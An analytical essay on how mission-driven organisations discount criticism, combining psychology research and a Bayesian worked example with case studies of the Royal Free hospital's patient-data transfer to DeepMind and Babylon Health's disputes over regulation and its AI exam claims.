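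In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want only if they can find justifications that seem reasonable. This limit may restrain technology companies less than other organisations, because engineers and scientists are trained to find flaws in studies, and nearly every study has some that could justify dismissing it.

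Even a strong argument may not help an outside critic. *Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013) found that people rejected outside critics of their group "regardless of argument quality". But a study can fail to find a difference between strong and weak arguments because it is too small, so Thürmer and McCrea's warning about the older experiments matters here. It would be worth repeating the study with a large sample and with evidence that participants could check for themselves.

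### What agreeing would cost

Research on moral convictions, which are attitudes people hold as matters of right and wrong, applies more directly to missions than the general research above. Skitka (2002) argues that these convictions are part of people's sense of who they are, so people are strongly motivated to protect them. For the sepsis team, admitting that the alert misses patients could mean giving up some of what they believed about themselves.

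In two earlier studies of a murder trial, Linda Skitka and David Houston (2001) examined how moral conviction affects judgements of fairness. They varied whether the defendant seemed guilty and whether the authorities had treated him properly. Participants thought it unfair to convict a man they believed innocent or to acquit one they believed guilty, even after a fair investigation and trial. They considered a guilty man's death equally fair whether vigilantes killed him or a court sentenced him to death. Proper procedure affected their judgements only when the defendant's guilt was uncertain.

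Critics of technology companies often complain about procedure, for example that a company did not ask for consent or skipped a review. If Skitka and Houston are right, staff who are certain that a product saves lives will tend to find such complaints irrelevant, while staff who are unsure will take them seriously. Certainty about the result would then be the main reason staff discount these complaints, and a team that had honestly measured its product's benefits and found them modest might listen better.

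In 2008, Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned whether moral conviction overrides concern for fair procedure. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that it often does, and that people with strong convictions accept or reject a decision mainly according to whether it is morally "correct". Their wording leaves some room for procedure to matter. Skitka's 2002 study also found that people with strong moral convictions about abortion, civil rights or immigration did not think political institutions less fair when those institutions posed no obvious threat to their position. Conviction therefore does not seem to produce a general distrust of authority, and a mission-driven company might get on well with its regulator until the regulator questions the mission.

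The content of a criticism may also matter. Rösler and colleagues (2021) suggest that people may be less defensive about criticism of their competence than about criticism of their morality. In most companies, "your software is inaccurate" is a criticism of competence, but staff at a company that exists to save patients may hear it as an accusation that they are hurting people. This is a guess, because Skitka's participants judged strangers in a courtroom and faced no criticism themselves.

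### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much suspicion of a critic can matter. In an illustrative case, a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its project is harmful, and an honest critic would object with probability 0.8 if it is harmful and 0.1 if it is not. If the critic objects, the team should raise its estimate of harm to about 47%. If the team instead believes the critic would be equally likely to object either way, the objection gives it no reason to move from 10%.

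It helps to imagine 10,000 such projects, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are not. An honest critic would object to 800 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, to 900 of the others. That makes 1,700 objections, and 800 of them are right. So one objection from a critic known to be honest raises the chance of harm from 10% to 800/1,700, or about 47%. Written as a formula:

P(harm | objection) = P(objection | harm) × P(harm) / P(objection)

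Now suppose the team thinks that the critic is 75% likely to be hostile, and that a hostile critic objects 90% of the time whether or not the project is harmful. Of the 10,000 projects, 7,500 face a hostile critic and 2,500 face an honest one.

| Critic | Objections to harmful projects | Objections to harmless projects | All objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 200 | 225 | 425 |
| Hostile | 675 | 6,075 | 6,750 |
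| Total | 875 | 6,300 | 7,175 |

Only 875 of the 7,175 objections concern harmful projects, so the team's estimate of the chance of harm rises only slightly, to about 12%. But 6,750 of the objections come from hostile critics, so the team becomes much more confident that this critic is hostile, moving from 75% to about 94%.

A critic gains little by persisting. If the same critic raises a second, separate objection, the team's estimate of the chance of harm stays at about 12%, while its belief that the critic is hostile reaches 97%. Two such objections from a critic the team trusted would have raised the estimate of harm to 88%. Several critics can have more effect if the team judges each of them separately, but it would take ten suspected critics to change the estimate as much as one trusted critic would. If the team treats its critics as a single hostile camp, even ten will barely change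 it.

The example also shows how conviction can make a team more suspicious of its critics. Two teams both start by thinking a critic is 25% likely to be hostile. One is almost sure that its project is safe and puts the chance of harm at 1%, while the other puts it at 50%. After one objection, the confident team thinks the critic is 74% likely to be hostile, and the uncertain team 40%. Both have reasoned correctly. An honest critic would seldom object to a safe project, so the safer a team believes its project is, the more likely it is to conclude that an objector is hostile.

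### When discounting is reasonable

A team that ends at 12% has followed the rules of probability. Some critics are hostile, and a competitor, or a short seller who profits when a company's shares fall, may object to a project whatever its merits. The team has discounted the criticism only if it lacked good grounds for the 75%.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, similarly argue that people are not necessarily irrational when the same evidence pushes their views further apart. They discuss a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Psychologists have often treated this result as irrational, since the same evidence can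 hardly support both sides.

Jern and colleagues show that the same evidence can rationally strengthen opposing views if people have different background beliefs. In their example, Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% likely that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that if the experts are wrong, their bias will affect their research, and a study could come out either way. If they are right, 90% of studies will find the truth. When she then sees one study on each side, she can dismiss the unwelcome one as biased, and her confidence rises from 80% to about 88% under Bayes' rule. Someone with the opposite beliefs would move just as far the other way. Jern and colleagues do not claim that participants in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this, only that the experiment cannot rule it out.

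Jern and colleagues also tested whether people update in this way. They gave 417 online participants a chart showing how common four diseases were, and then two contradictory test results for a patient. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to. For some, the chart made one of the results much less believable, so that a good reasoner would dismiss it and become more certain of the original diagnosis. Among participants who were reminded that the two tests could not both be right, 43% did become more certain, compared with 22% when there was no reason to prefer either result. Without the reminder, the most common reaction was still to become less certain. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support", which seems fair, because people are somewhat sensitive to good reasons for dismissing evidence but many do not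 reason this way.

An outsider therefore cannot infer bias just because a company became more confident after criticism. There is a further test, though. Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that on the standard Bayesian account you cannot predict which way your own opinion will move, because your present opinion must already equal the average of the opinions you expect to hold later. (Dorst himself thinks that predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to give up some standard assumptions to say so.)

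In the worked example, an objection raises the team's belief that the critic is hostile from 75% to 94%. If the critic looks at the project and does not object, that belief must therefore fall, in this case to about 27%. A team violates Bayes' rule if it treats every objection as evidence of hostility but does not treat silence or approval as evidence against it. It also violates the rule if it expects next year's criticism to make it more sure of itself, whatever the critics say.

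The mistake is most likely in the 75% itself. Hornsey's participants distrusted even foreigners who knew the country well, and the partisans in Waytz and colleagues' experiment changed their view of their opponents' motives when they were paid to be accurate. In both cases people seem to have assumed a motive without checking it. Once a team has made such an assumption, its later reasoning will not correct it, because each new objection seems to confirm it.

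Checking whether a critic is hostile need not take long. Suppose the team finds one earlier project that proved harmless and that this critic examined and did not object to. The probability of not objecting to such a project is 0.9 for an honest critic and 0.1 for a hostile one. This lowers the chance that the critic is hostile from 75% to 25%, and the same objection then raises the chance of harm to 23% instead of 12%. With a second case like it, the objection would raise the chance of harm to about 41%, close to the figure for a fully trusted critic.

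The team can often assess an objection without judging the critic's motives. The example treats an objection as a bare yes or no, but most critics give reasons, and some supply evidence. If the researcher who complained about the sepsis alert sends a list of patients it missed, the company can check those patients' records, which are the same whoever sent the list. A hostile critic may have picked the worst cases, so the team would also need to count how often the alert fails overall.

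## Patient data at the Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In July 2015 doctors at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), approached DeepMind about software for acute kidney injury. Researchers link this sudden loss of kidney function to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. A blood test can detect it, but the result may not reach a kidney specialist in time. DeepMind, a Google-owned company that had never provided health services, agreed to build Streams, a phone app that would alert the right doctor within seconds.

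The dispute was about patients' records, and hardly anyone objected to the project's aim. It is unusually well documented, with sources that include letters from the NHS's confidentiality watchdog and a complaint that an academic journal printed in full. Readers can therefore compare what DeepMind told its critics with what it had already heard from people it had less reason to distrust.

### The agreement and the transfer

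The fullest account of the first year is *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), by Julia Powles, a legal scholar then at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story for New Scientist. It describes an eight-page agreement that the hospital and Google UK signed on 29 September 2015. The agreement covered kidney alerts, but it also allowed DeepMind to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and it did not rule out the use of AI.

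The hospital began sending the records on 18 November to servers that a contractor ran for Google. The records identified about 1.6 million patients and went back five years. They included every admission, discharge and transfer, every blood test, and data from emergency and critical care. The hospital had neither told the patients nor asked for their consent. The two organisations had not consulted the data protection regulator or the bodies that oversee health research and medical devices. They had completed a standard self-assessment of computer security, which an NHS agency reviewed in December, after the transfer.

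In January 2016 the Royal Free and DeepMind also signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding. They hoped to work on predicting deaths and readmissions, managing beds, and reading the heart traces of babies during labour. The hospital expected a "reputational gain" from a partner "focused on a highly impactful mission". According to Powles and Hodson, DeepMind wanted a place to test its products and, above all, data for machine-learning research. The public learned of the memorandum in June, through a freedom of information request.

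DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without saying how many records it held or what was in them. New Scientist published the details on 29 April. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News (2016) that DeepMind had made "all this public" two months earlier. According to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, the hospital's first response wrongly said that DeepMind would receive no data that identified patients, which the hospital later corrected.

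A hospital spokesperson also told the Guardian that the agreement was the same as 1,500 others with outside organisations. One angry patient quoted this remark back to the hospital in eve.gd's *On neural networks and health data privacy* (2016). Powles and Hodson report that about 1,500 organisations had completed the security self-assessment, which may be where the hospital got its figure. If so, the comparison was of little use, because the self-assessment did not cover which records an organisation received or why it needed them.

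### Direct care and implied consent

UK data protection law distinguishes a data controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from a data processor, which handles them on the controller's instructions. The hospital and DeepMind agreed that the hospital was the controller and DeepMind only a processor. Under the law at the time, this made the hospital responsible for any breach.

NHS confidentiality rules also normally require a hospital to get a patient's explicit consent before it passes an identifiable record to an outside organisation. The main exception is direct care, meaning the care of an identified individual, for which the hospital can treat consent as implied. A surgeon who hands a patient over to a nurse after an operation can share the notes, because any patient would expect it. Research and health service planning count as indirect care, which requires either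 consent or a special approval that the hospital can seek through a committee of the Health Research Authority.

The Royal Free and DeepMind cited direct care as the justification for holding data on everyone in the dataset. The hospital said that kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients. Powles and Hodson point out that as many as five sixths might therefore never need the app. The dataset also included people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospital for good, or had died. Powles and Hodson argue that if the possibility of someday needing the app were enough to justify holding a patient's record, DeepMind could have held the record of every patient in the NHS.

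DeepMind's critics sometimes underrated its answer to this. An alert app in daily use could plausibly need access to a great many records, because nobody knows on admission who will develop kidney injury, and doctors detect it partly by comparing a new blood test with earlier ones. Powles and Hodson cited the setting of broken bones as an example of irrelevant data, but about a quarter of elderly patients with a broken hip develop kidney injury. Hospitals also routinely keep everyone's history in commercial record systems in case a doctor needs it.

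Doctors did not start using Streams in daily care until January 2017, so for about 14 months the records could only have served for testing. DeepMind said that it had developed the app with simulated data, which makes it harder to see why it needed 1.6 million real records. The Royal Free London trust later said that it had used real data to check that the app showed patient information accurately before anyone relied on it. That is a good reason to use some real records, but it does not explain why the test required all of them.

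### What the watchdogs found

Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, advised the health service on confidentiality but could not yet issue formal rulings. Her panel met the hospital and DeepMind in May 2016. The next month, in a letter titled *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel*, Caldicott (2016) wrote that she understood a few clinicians were using the app as a pilot. She asked whether the amount of data was proportionate, and sent a copy of the letter to Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led its health work.

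By October the National Data Guardian had learned that the hospital was only testing a prototype. In *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016), she told the Information Commissioner that nobody had yet received care through the app, so implied consent for direct care was the wrong legal basis. She also thought the hospital had told patients too little and that the contract lacked necessary controls. She proposed suggesting that the hospital consider taking the data back.

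In December 2016, Caldicott told the hospital in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016) that developing a technology was not direct care, even if the finished product would provide it. Suleyman and DeepMind's strategy lead, Will Cavendish, received copies. After further explanations from the hospital, she concluded in a February 2017 letter that the purpose of the transfer had been to test Streams (quoted in ITPro, *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*).

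The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* lists breaches of four principles. The hospital had not processed the data fairly and lawfully, had shared more than it needed to, had not respected patients' rights, and had not kept adequate control over its processor.

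The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, thought the hospital could have avoided these problems. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, she wrote that the hospital had carried out its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data. Powles and Hodson date the start of the assessment to 8 October 2015, so the hospital apparently began it before the transfer and finished it afterwards. Denham was also not convinced that testing the app required 1.6 million records. She expected that the hospital could fix the problems and continue the project.

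According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the regulator asked the hospital to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. It could have fined the hospital up to £500,000 but did not. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman doubted that the regulator could have met the legal test for a fine, which required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

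The ICO made no finding of a breach against DeepMind because it accepted that the company was a processor, and only controllers were then liable, as ITPro reported in *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, because it had considerable freedom to decide how to use the data and the hospital could not really supervise it. Caldicott had also noticed that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers. The ruling reflects the legal duty placed on the hospital and is not evidence that DeepMind behaved well.

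### Suleyman's defence

ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential* (2016) reports an interview Suleyman gave to Wired while the ICO was investigating. He said DeepMind "absolutely had good reason" to access the records and that its agreement was entirely standard, and he invited people to compare it with other software suppliers' agreements.

According to ITPro's summary, Suleyman also claimed that critics were just trying to tarnish the company's reputation. If that is accurate, he assumed they were hostile in a way that would make their objections worthless as evidence. But the summary is the reporter's, and none of Suleyman's quoted words attack anyone's motives.

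Critics had asked why DeepMind tested Streams without approaching the medical devices regulator. Suleyman replied that it had not needed approval because "we were really only in testing and development". He then defended the use of the records by saying that patients give implied consent for their direct care. The first answer undermines the second for the reason Caldicott gave that October. If DeepMind was only testing the app, the records were not being used to care for anyone.

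Some of his other statements defended DeepMind's data security, which the critics had not questioned. The campaign group medConfidential, in *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients*, quotes him as saying that "as Googlers" his team had "the very best privacy and secure infrastructure". That may well have been true, and the ICO's findings did not concern a leak or a theft, but good security does not give a company the right to hold the records.

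### Forty-seven complaints about one article

Powles and Hodson's article appeared in the journal Health and Technology in March 2017. Besides the legal argument, it contained some harsh language, such as "secretive deals and specious claims". On 15 May Dominic King, DeepMind's clinical lead, sent the editor a complaint that listed 37 "factual inaccuracies and unevidenced statements" and ten breaches of the journal's guidelines. Three of DeepMind's clinicians and three of its advisers signed the complaint on behalf of the health team.

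The editor later printed the whole complaint in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018). The complaint called 20 of the 37 passages "factually incorrect" and another five "misleading", but many of these were legal judgements or facts that DeepMind did not really dispute. One of the 37 replies begins "We agree". Powles and Hodson had written, for example, that nobody told the patients about the transfer or asked for their consent. DeepMind called this misleading, arguing that software of this kind did not require consent and that a hospital could not practically obtain it, but neither argument makes the statement less true.

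Still, several of DeepMind's points were good. Powles and Hodson had said there was no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on the hospital's instructions. DeepMind quoted a clause from the 2015 agreement that required the processor to follow the controller's instructions and use the data only to provide the agreed services. DeepMind was also right that data protection law did not then apply directly to processors, so if it was a processor, the article had assigned some of the hospital's duties to the company.

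The article was also wrong to say that DeepMind had skipped a required registration with the medical devices regulator before testing Streams. DeepMind said it had not needed to register, and the regulator confirmed this later in May in response to a freedom of information request. DeepMind also showed that it had been more open about its wider ambitions than the article suggested. At the launch in February 2016, Suleyman had told the Guardian that he hoped to add alerts for sepsis and that the app might use AI in future.

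The complaint was much weaker on the legal basis for the transfer. DeepMind wrote that no reasonable interpretation could describe Streams as anything but direct care. Its main argument was that the hospital's clinicians had decided which data they needed, and it pointed out twice that Powles and Hodson were not clinicians. But Caldicott was a fellow of two medical royal colleges, had been in touch with both organisations and had praised the potential benefits of their work. She had rejected the direct-care argument five months earlier, in the letter copied to Suleyman.

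She is hard to dismiss as an ignorant or hostile critic, so her opinion should have made DeepMind noticeably less sure of its position, even though the company was entitled to disagree with her and the ICO had not yet ruled. The complaint does not mention her. The company's leaders had seen her letter, though the clinicians who signed the complaint may not have. Here the complaint looks like discounting, whereas on the contract clause and the device registration DeepMind was simply answering its critics.

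Sky News revealed Caldicott's February letter on the evening of the day DeepMind complained, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). The hospital was expecting the story and had invited Sky's cameras in because it feared an entirely negative report, according to its message published by Healthwatch Camden as *Royal Free London/DeepMind media coverage 16th May 2017* (2017). There is no evidence that DeepMind timed its complaint around the story.

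The ten complaints about guidelines mostly concerned sources. DeepMind objected that only 28 of the article's 102 references came from academic publications, and that the others included journalism, letters and a blog. Kun replied that guidelines are not strict rules and that the journal had reviewed the article properly. He and his board decided to publish the complaint in full, with a reply from Powles and Hodson. This was fair because readers could judge each point for themselves, although they had to wait until April 2018.

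Powles and Hodson (2018) answered all 47 points in *Response to DeepMind*. They accused the company of presenting differences of interpretation as errors and of repeatedly arguing that whatever clinicians wanted must be right. They asked what the rest of the patient data was for if none had gone into developing the software and testing had used only a tiny sample. They also wrote that DeepMind prioritised its own views and those of advisers it had chosen, while trying to discredit outsiders.

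Powles and Hodson's reply has weaknesses too. They said that DeepMind presented no new facts, which understates the importance of the contract clause. They did not deny that the clause existed, but reported that when they asked the hospital for its instructions to DeepMind, it could produce only the original agreement. That makes the clause a much weaker safeguard, but their article had still described the contract inaccurately. They conceded that they could have chosen a better word than "expertise" when they wrote that DeepMind had none in health, and accepted that broken bones can contribute to kidney injury.

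### The apology

DeepMind apologised on the day of the ICO's ruling, seven weeks after the complaint. Suleyman and King wrote the apology, and King had also signed the complaint.

| Subject | Complaint, 15 May 2017 | Apology, 3 July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling patients | Consent was neither necessary nor practical | The company had not done enough to make patients and the public aware |
| Openness | It was "factually incorrect" to call its deals secretive | It was a mistake not to publicise the work when it began in 2015 |
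| The 2015 agreement | Its wording was deliberately restrictive | It could have been much more detailed about the project and the rules |
| Whose views counted | Clinicians had decided which data they needed | The company had thought too much about clinicians and too little about patients and the public |

Some of this is a change of emphasis. DeepMind could regret its silence in 2015 and still deny the article's claim that its deals "continued" to be secretive. It could also apologise for its conduct and still think the article contained mistakes. The change on whose views counted is more substantial, because the complaint had relied on clinicians' judgement throughout. Suleyman and King now admitted that DeepMind had treated Streams as technology for clinicians and had been wrong not to make it accountable to patients.

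They admitted less about the law. They reported that the ICO and Caldicott were not satisfied with the legal basis, but did not say that DeepMind had been wrong to rely on direct care. They did not mention Powles and Hodson or the complaint. They also began the apology with the mission, telling readers that dozens of people in UK hospitals would die preventable deaths that day.

The hospital was the one in breach, but it sounded less sorry. After Caldicott's letter leaked, a spokesperson had said that the trust took her conclusions seriously but was proud of its work with DeepMind and would "continue to be bold and brave" for its patients.

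After apologising, DeepMind continued its complaint with another letter to the journal, which arrived on 28 July. Powles and Hodson quote DeepMind as dismissing their work for focusing on a "now-superseded" agreement and as saying that the ICO had in part reached "completely different conclusions". The ICO did differ from the critics on DeepMind's status as a processor, but it largely agreed with them on the legal basis, the amount of data and the lack of notice to patients. Powles and Hodson add that the letter rebutted accusations they had never made, such as illegal data mining. Kun mentions correspondence with both sides until December 2017, but no attempt by DeepMind to withdraw anything. The journal published the complaint and the July letter on 26 April 2018, almost ten months after the apology.

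### What became of Streams

The hospital commissioned the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit that the ICO had asked for, and published it in 2018. The audit covered the arrangements then in force, which Linklaters found lawful. According to DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, three of the recommendations concerned the company, one of which was a minor amendment to its paperwork.

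A better test of the mission was whether Streams helped patients. In November 2016 ITPro reported, citing the hospital, that earlier diagnosis would save around 10,000 patients a year. Alistair Connell and colleagues published *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions* in 2019. Several of them, including King, worked for or advised DeepMind. The study compared emergency patients with kidney injury before and after the Royal Free introduced the app, along with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol. It used a second hospital without these changes as a comparison.

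Staff at the Royal Free recognised kidney injury faster after the change. But Connell and colleagues found no immediate improvement in the share of patients whose kidneys had recovered by discharge, 30-day survival, the need for dialysis or the length of stay. Recovery improved gradually at the Royal Free, but not significantly more than at the other hospital. The study covered only five months after the launch, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also could not separate the effect of the app from that of the team and the protocol.

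Skitka and Houston found that people who are certain of a good outcome tend to care less about procedure, which is why the result matters for the earlier dispute. When DeepMind complained to the journal, it could cite early feedback from clinicians that Streams helped them respond faster, though nobody had yet shown that patients recovered better. The company had good reason to hope that Streams would save lives, but not to be certain of it.

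DeepMind had promised that Royal Free data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. Powles and Hodson had replied that the contract should say so. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, and by September 2019 the hospital had signed new agreements with Google to replace those with DeepMind. This change shows why the critics wanted binding terms, since the team that made the promise no longer controlled the product. The change did not itself break the promise, because moving a contract to Google does not link anyone's hospital record to a Google account. Google announced in August 2021 that it was shutting Streams down.

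Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He first relied on data protection law, but dropped that claim after the UK Supreme Court ruled in Lloyd v Google that people could not claim damages under the Data Protection Act 1998 merely for losing control of their data. In 2022 he brought a claim for misuse of private information instead.

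In Prismall v Google, Prismall sued for the whole group without evidence about each person, so he had to show that even the least affected member had a viable claim. For some patients, DeepMind might have received only a brief record of a visit with nothing sensitive in it, and some might have made their treatment public themselves. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, holding that such a person had no realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy or more than trivial damage. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

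Neither court decided that the transfer had been lawful. A patient with a sensitive record could have had a stronger claim, but few people would sue Google on their own for the modest damages a court might award. DeepMind therefore received no penalty from a regulator and paid no damages, and the main harm to the company was to its reputation.

### Belief and the other explanations

Ignorance of the rules probably best explains how the affair began. DeepMind was new to health care and later said it had underestimated the rules. The hospital had less excuse, because NHS organisations have a senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, called a Caldicott Guardian after Dame Fiona Caldicott, who led an earlier review. According to Powles and Hodson, the Royal Free had no record of its guardian reviewing the agreement until months after it was signed, and that review was apparently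 prompted by the public criticism.

But ignorance does not explain what happened after Caldicott raised her concerns, because someone who has overlooked a rule should correct the mistake soon after learning of it. The two organisations replaced their agreement in November 2016 with a longer and stricter one, but the hospital confirmed in a press release, quoted by medConfidential, that the number of patients whose data Streams would process had not changed. Six months later DeepMind was still telling the journal that its use of the data was "entirely justified".

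Others suspected deceit, including medConfidential (2017), which in one submission accused DeepMind of misleading the public in 2016, 2017 or both. Its best evidence is DeepMind's October 2015 application to the Health Research Authority, which medConfidential quotes in a letter to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group. DeepMind wrote that the hospital had fully approved research on anonymised records, provided that an ethics committee also agreed. But DeepMind told the press that any research would also need a separate agreement with the hospital. Powles and Hodson say that the authority granted the application in November, three months before DeepMind launched Streams as an app without AI.

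That was selective, but not a lie. Suleyman had said at the launch that the app might use AI later, and Caldicott's panel heard in May 2016 that DeepMind hoped eventually to improve on the NHS's method of detecting kidney injury. The hospital says that no AI research took place on the data. Even Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt that the company meant its promises about Google accounts, but they objected that patients should not have to rely on its sincerity.

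Money and competition are harder to assess. Powles and Hodson found no mention of payment in the 2015 agreement, but valuable data and a hospital to test products in are good commercial reasons for a deal. A company that sincerely wanted to improve kidney care would also have wanted both, so it is not clear from the deal which motive mattered more. There is little sign that DeepMind was racing a particular rival.

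Legal caution may explain the timing of the apology better than a change of heart. In May 2017 the ICO was still investigating, and admitting fault could have harmed both DeepMind and the hospital. By July the regulator had held the hospital responsible, so DeepMind could apologise with little legal risk. But a cautious company would probably have said nothing to the journal during the investigation, and would have had little reason to send another letter after the case ended.

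Belief in the mission explains the content of DeepMind's replies better. The company kept citing lives saved and what doctors wanted, and its apology described the same preoccupation. Someone who thinks doctors already speak for patients can easily see an objection about consent as a misunderstanding of medicine. This is close to noble-cause reasoning, although nobody at DeepMind is on record as saying that the app justified breaking a rule, and they seem to have thought there was no breach.

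Professional loyalty could have had much the same effect, since most of the complaint's signatories were doctors defending other doctors' judgement. Internal messages from the spring of 2017 might show whether anyone at DeepMind took Caldicott's letters seriously and how colleagues replied, but none are public. Belief in the mission probably made the company slower to accept the legal objection. Whether the original transfer would have gone differently without that belief is much less clear.

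## Digital health startups: Babylon Health and Theranos

Babylon Health was a London startup that offered video appointments with family doctors (GPs) and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms. Theranos was a Californian company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Both promised to improve health care for almost everyone, and both attacked people who questioned their technology. Theranos dissolved in 2018, and Babylon filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

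Belief in the mission probably explains a fair amount of what Babylon did. It explains much less of what Holmes did, since a jury convicted her of fraud. But Theranos could hardly have lasted 15 years without many other people believing in it.

### Babylon's dispute with its regulator

Ali Parsa founded Babylon in 2013. Jackson (2018) reports in *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive* that the company's stated mission was to give everyone in the world an "accessible and affordable" health service. By June 2018 it had more than 50,000 users in London through GP at Hand, its service for NHS patients, and over two million members in Rwanda. Rwanda was an unlikely source of quick profits, so the expansion there is slight evidence that the company sincerely believed in its mission, though two million members would also appeal to investors.

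The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England, visited Babylon in July 2017. Its inspectors worried that patients could misuse prescriptions and that Babylon did not always share information with a patient's regular GP. Babylon thought the report contained errors and asked the High Court to stop the CQC from publishing it. The court refused, and the report came out on 8 December. Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, then presented the dispute as part of the company's mission, saying that as a leader in digital health care it had "a duty to point out the shortcomings of the regulator" (Digital Health News, *Babylon Health Services says it has ‘duty’ to point out CQC ‘shortcomings’*, 2017).

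Babylon had gone further in private emails, threatening to claim damages if it lost business because of the CQC's report, according to Digital Health News' *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (2018). Babylon also alleged "an appearance of bias", because the CQC's chief inspector of primary care had roles at two organisations that it expected to become competitors.

Babylon's challenge was partly reasonable. It is fair to ask about a regulator's outside interests, and the CQC did make minor amendments to the report. The judge also allowed Babylon to seek a full review, though only on "limited grounds", according to Digital Health News' *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC* (2017). Babylon then dropped the case and paid £11,000 towards the CQC's costs. But the inspector's other jobs did not affect whether patients could misuse prescriptions, and Babylon could check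 that in its own records.

Babylon also fixed the problems. The CQC rated it "good" overall in 2019 and "outstanding" for leadership, according to Digital Health News (2019). By then Babylon was monitoring all its prescriptions, and its doctors could prescribe only from a list of medicines it had assessed for risk. It also asked every patient for permission to inform their GP. The CQC had formally required better monitoring of prescriptions, so Babylon had little choice. Still, its public statements made it seem less responsive than it was, because it disputed the criticism in public while acting on it in its clinics.

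### The exam result

In June 2018 Parsa announced that Babylon's AI had scored 81% on questions from the exam that trainee GPs must pass. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. He said the results brought humanity closer to "a world where no one is denied safe and accurate health advice".

The claims in the study behind the announcement were much more cautious. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave the system 15 practice cases for the written part of the exam and 36 for the clinical part. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the system's first three suggestions. The system got 13 of the 15 written cases and 27 of the 36 clinical cases right.

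The 81% seems to be the average of those two percentages, which gives each written case more than twice the weight of each clinical one. Across all 51 cases, the system got 40 right, or 78%. With so few cases, a system that is right 72% of the time on average would score at least 78% about one time in five.

Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the result "cannot be taken as a demonstration of an ability to pass" the whole exam, which tests many skills besides diagnosis. They also noted that Babylon had not yet released the version they tested, so the score did not apply to the chatbot patients were using.

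In the main experiment, seven doctors and the system questioned GPs who acted out cases from a set of 100. The system's list of possible conditions included the right one in 80.0% of cases, compared with 83.9% for the average doctor. Its advice on how urgently to seek help was safe in 97.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% for the doctors. An outside doctor rated 83% of the system's lists as acceptable, but one of Babylon's own GPs accepted only 52%, a smaller share than from any of the seven doctors.

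Razzaki and colleagues then adjusted the system to give shorter lists, and the GPs' ratings improved. This resembles the habit Ditto and Lopez found of testing again when the first result is unwelcome, but Razzaki and colleagues published both results and admitted that they had too little data to explain the gap.

The Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, attacked the announcement. Its vice-chair, Martin Marshall, said that no app would ever be able to do what a GP does, and that the practice questions did not necessarily represent the real exam. Butt, himself a member, told MobiHealthNews that the college was "shoring-up an outmoded and financially self-interested status quo". He attributed the criticism to the critic's motives, as the partisans studied by Waytz and colleagues did.

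Butt had some grounds for this. In *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, a study of Babylon's expansion, Powell (2026) explains that the NHS pays GP practices a flat rate per patient. GP at Hand mostly attracted healthier than average patients, which left other practices with less money and a higher share of patients who needed a lot of care. GPs therefore had a financial reason to dislike Babylon. Butt also said that the college had issued its statement hours before the study came out. Marshall's claim about every possible app was far too sweeping. But his point about the practice questions was a factual claim, and GPs' incomes don't affect whether it was right.

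In November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) criticised Babylon's study more carefully in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in the medical journal The Lancet. They objected that doctors, not ordinary patients, had entered the symptoms. Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) quotes their conclusion that the study offered no convincing evidence that the system could beat doctors "in any realistic situation", and that the system might do "significantly worse". They also praised Babylon for describing the system in some detail.

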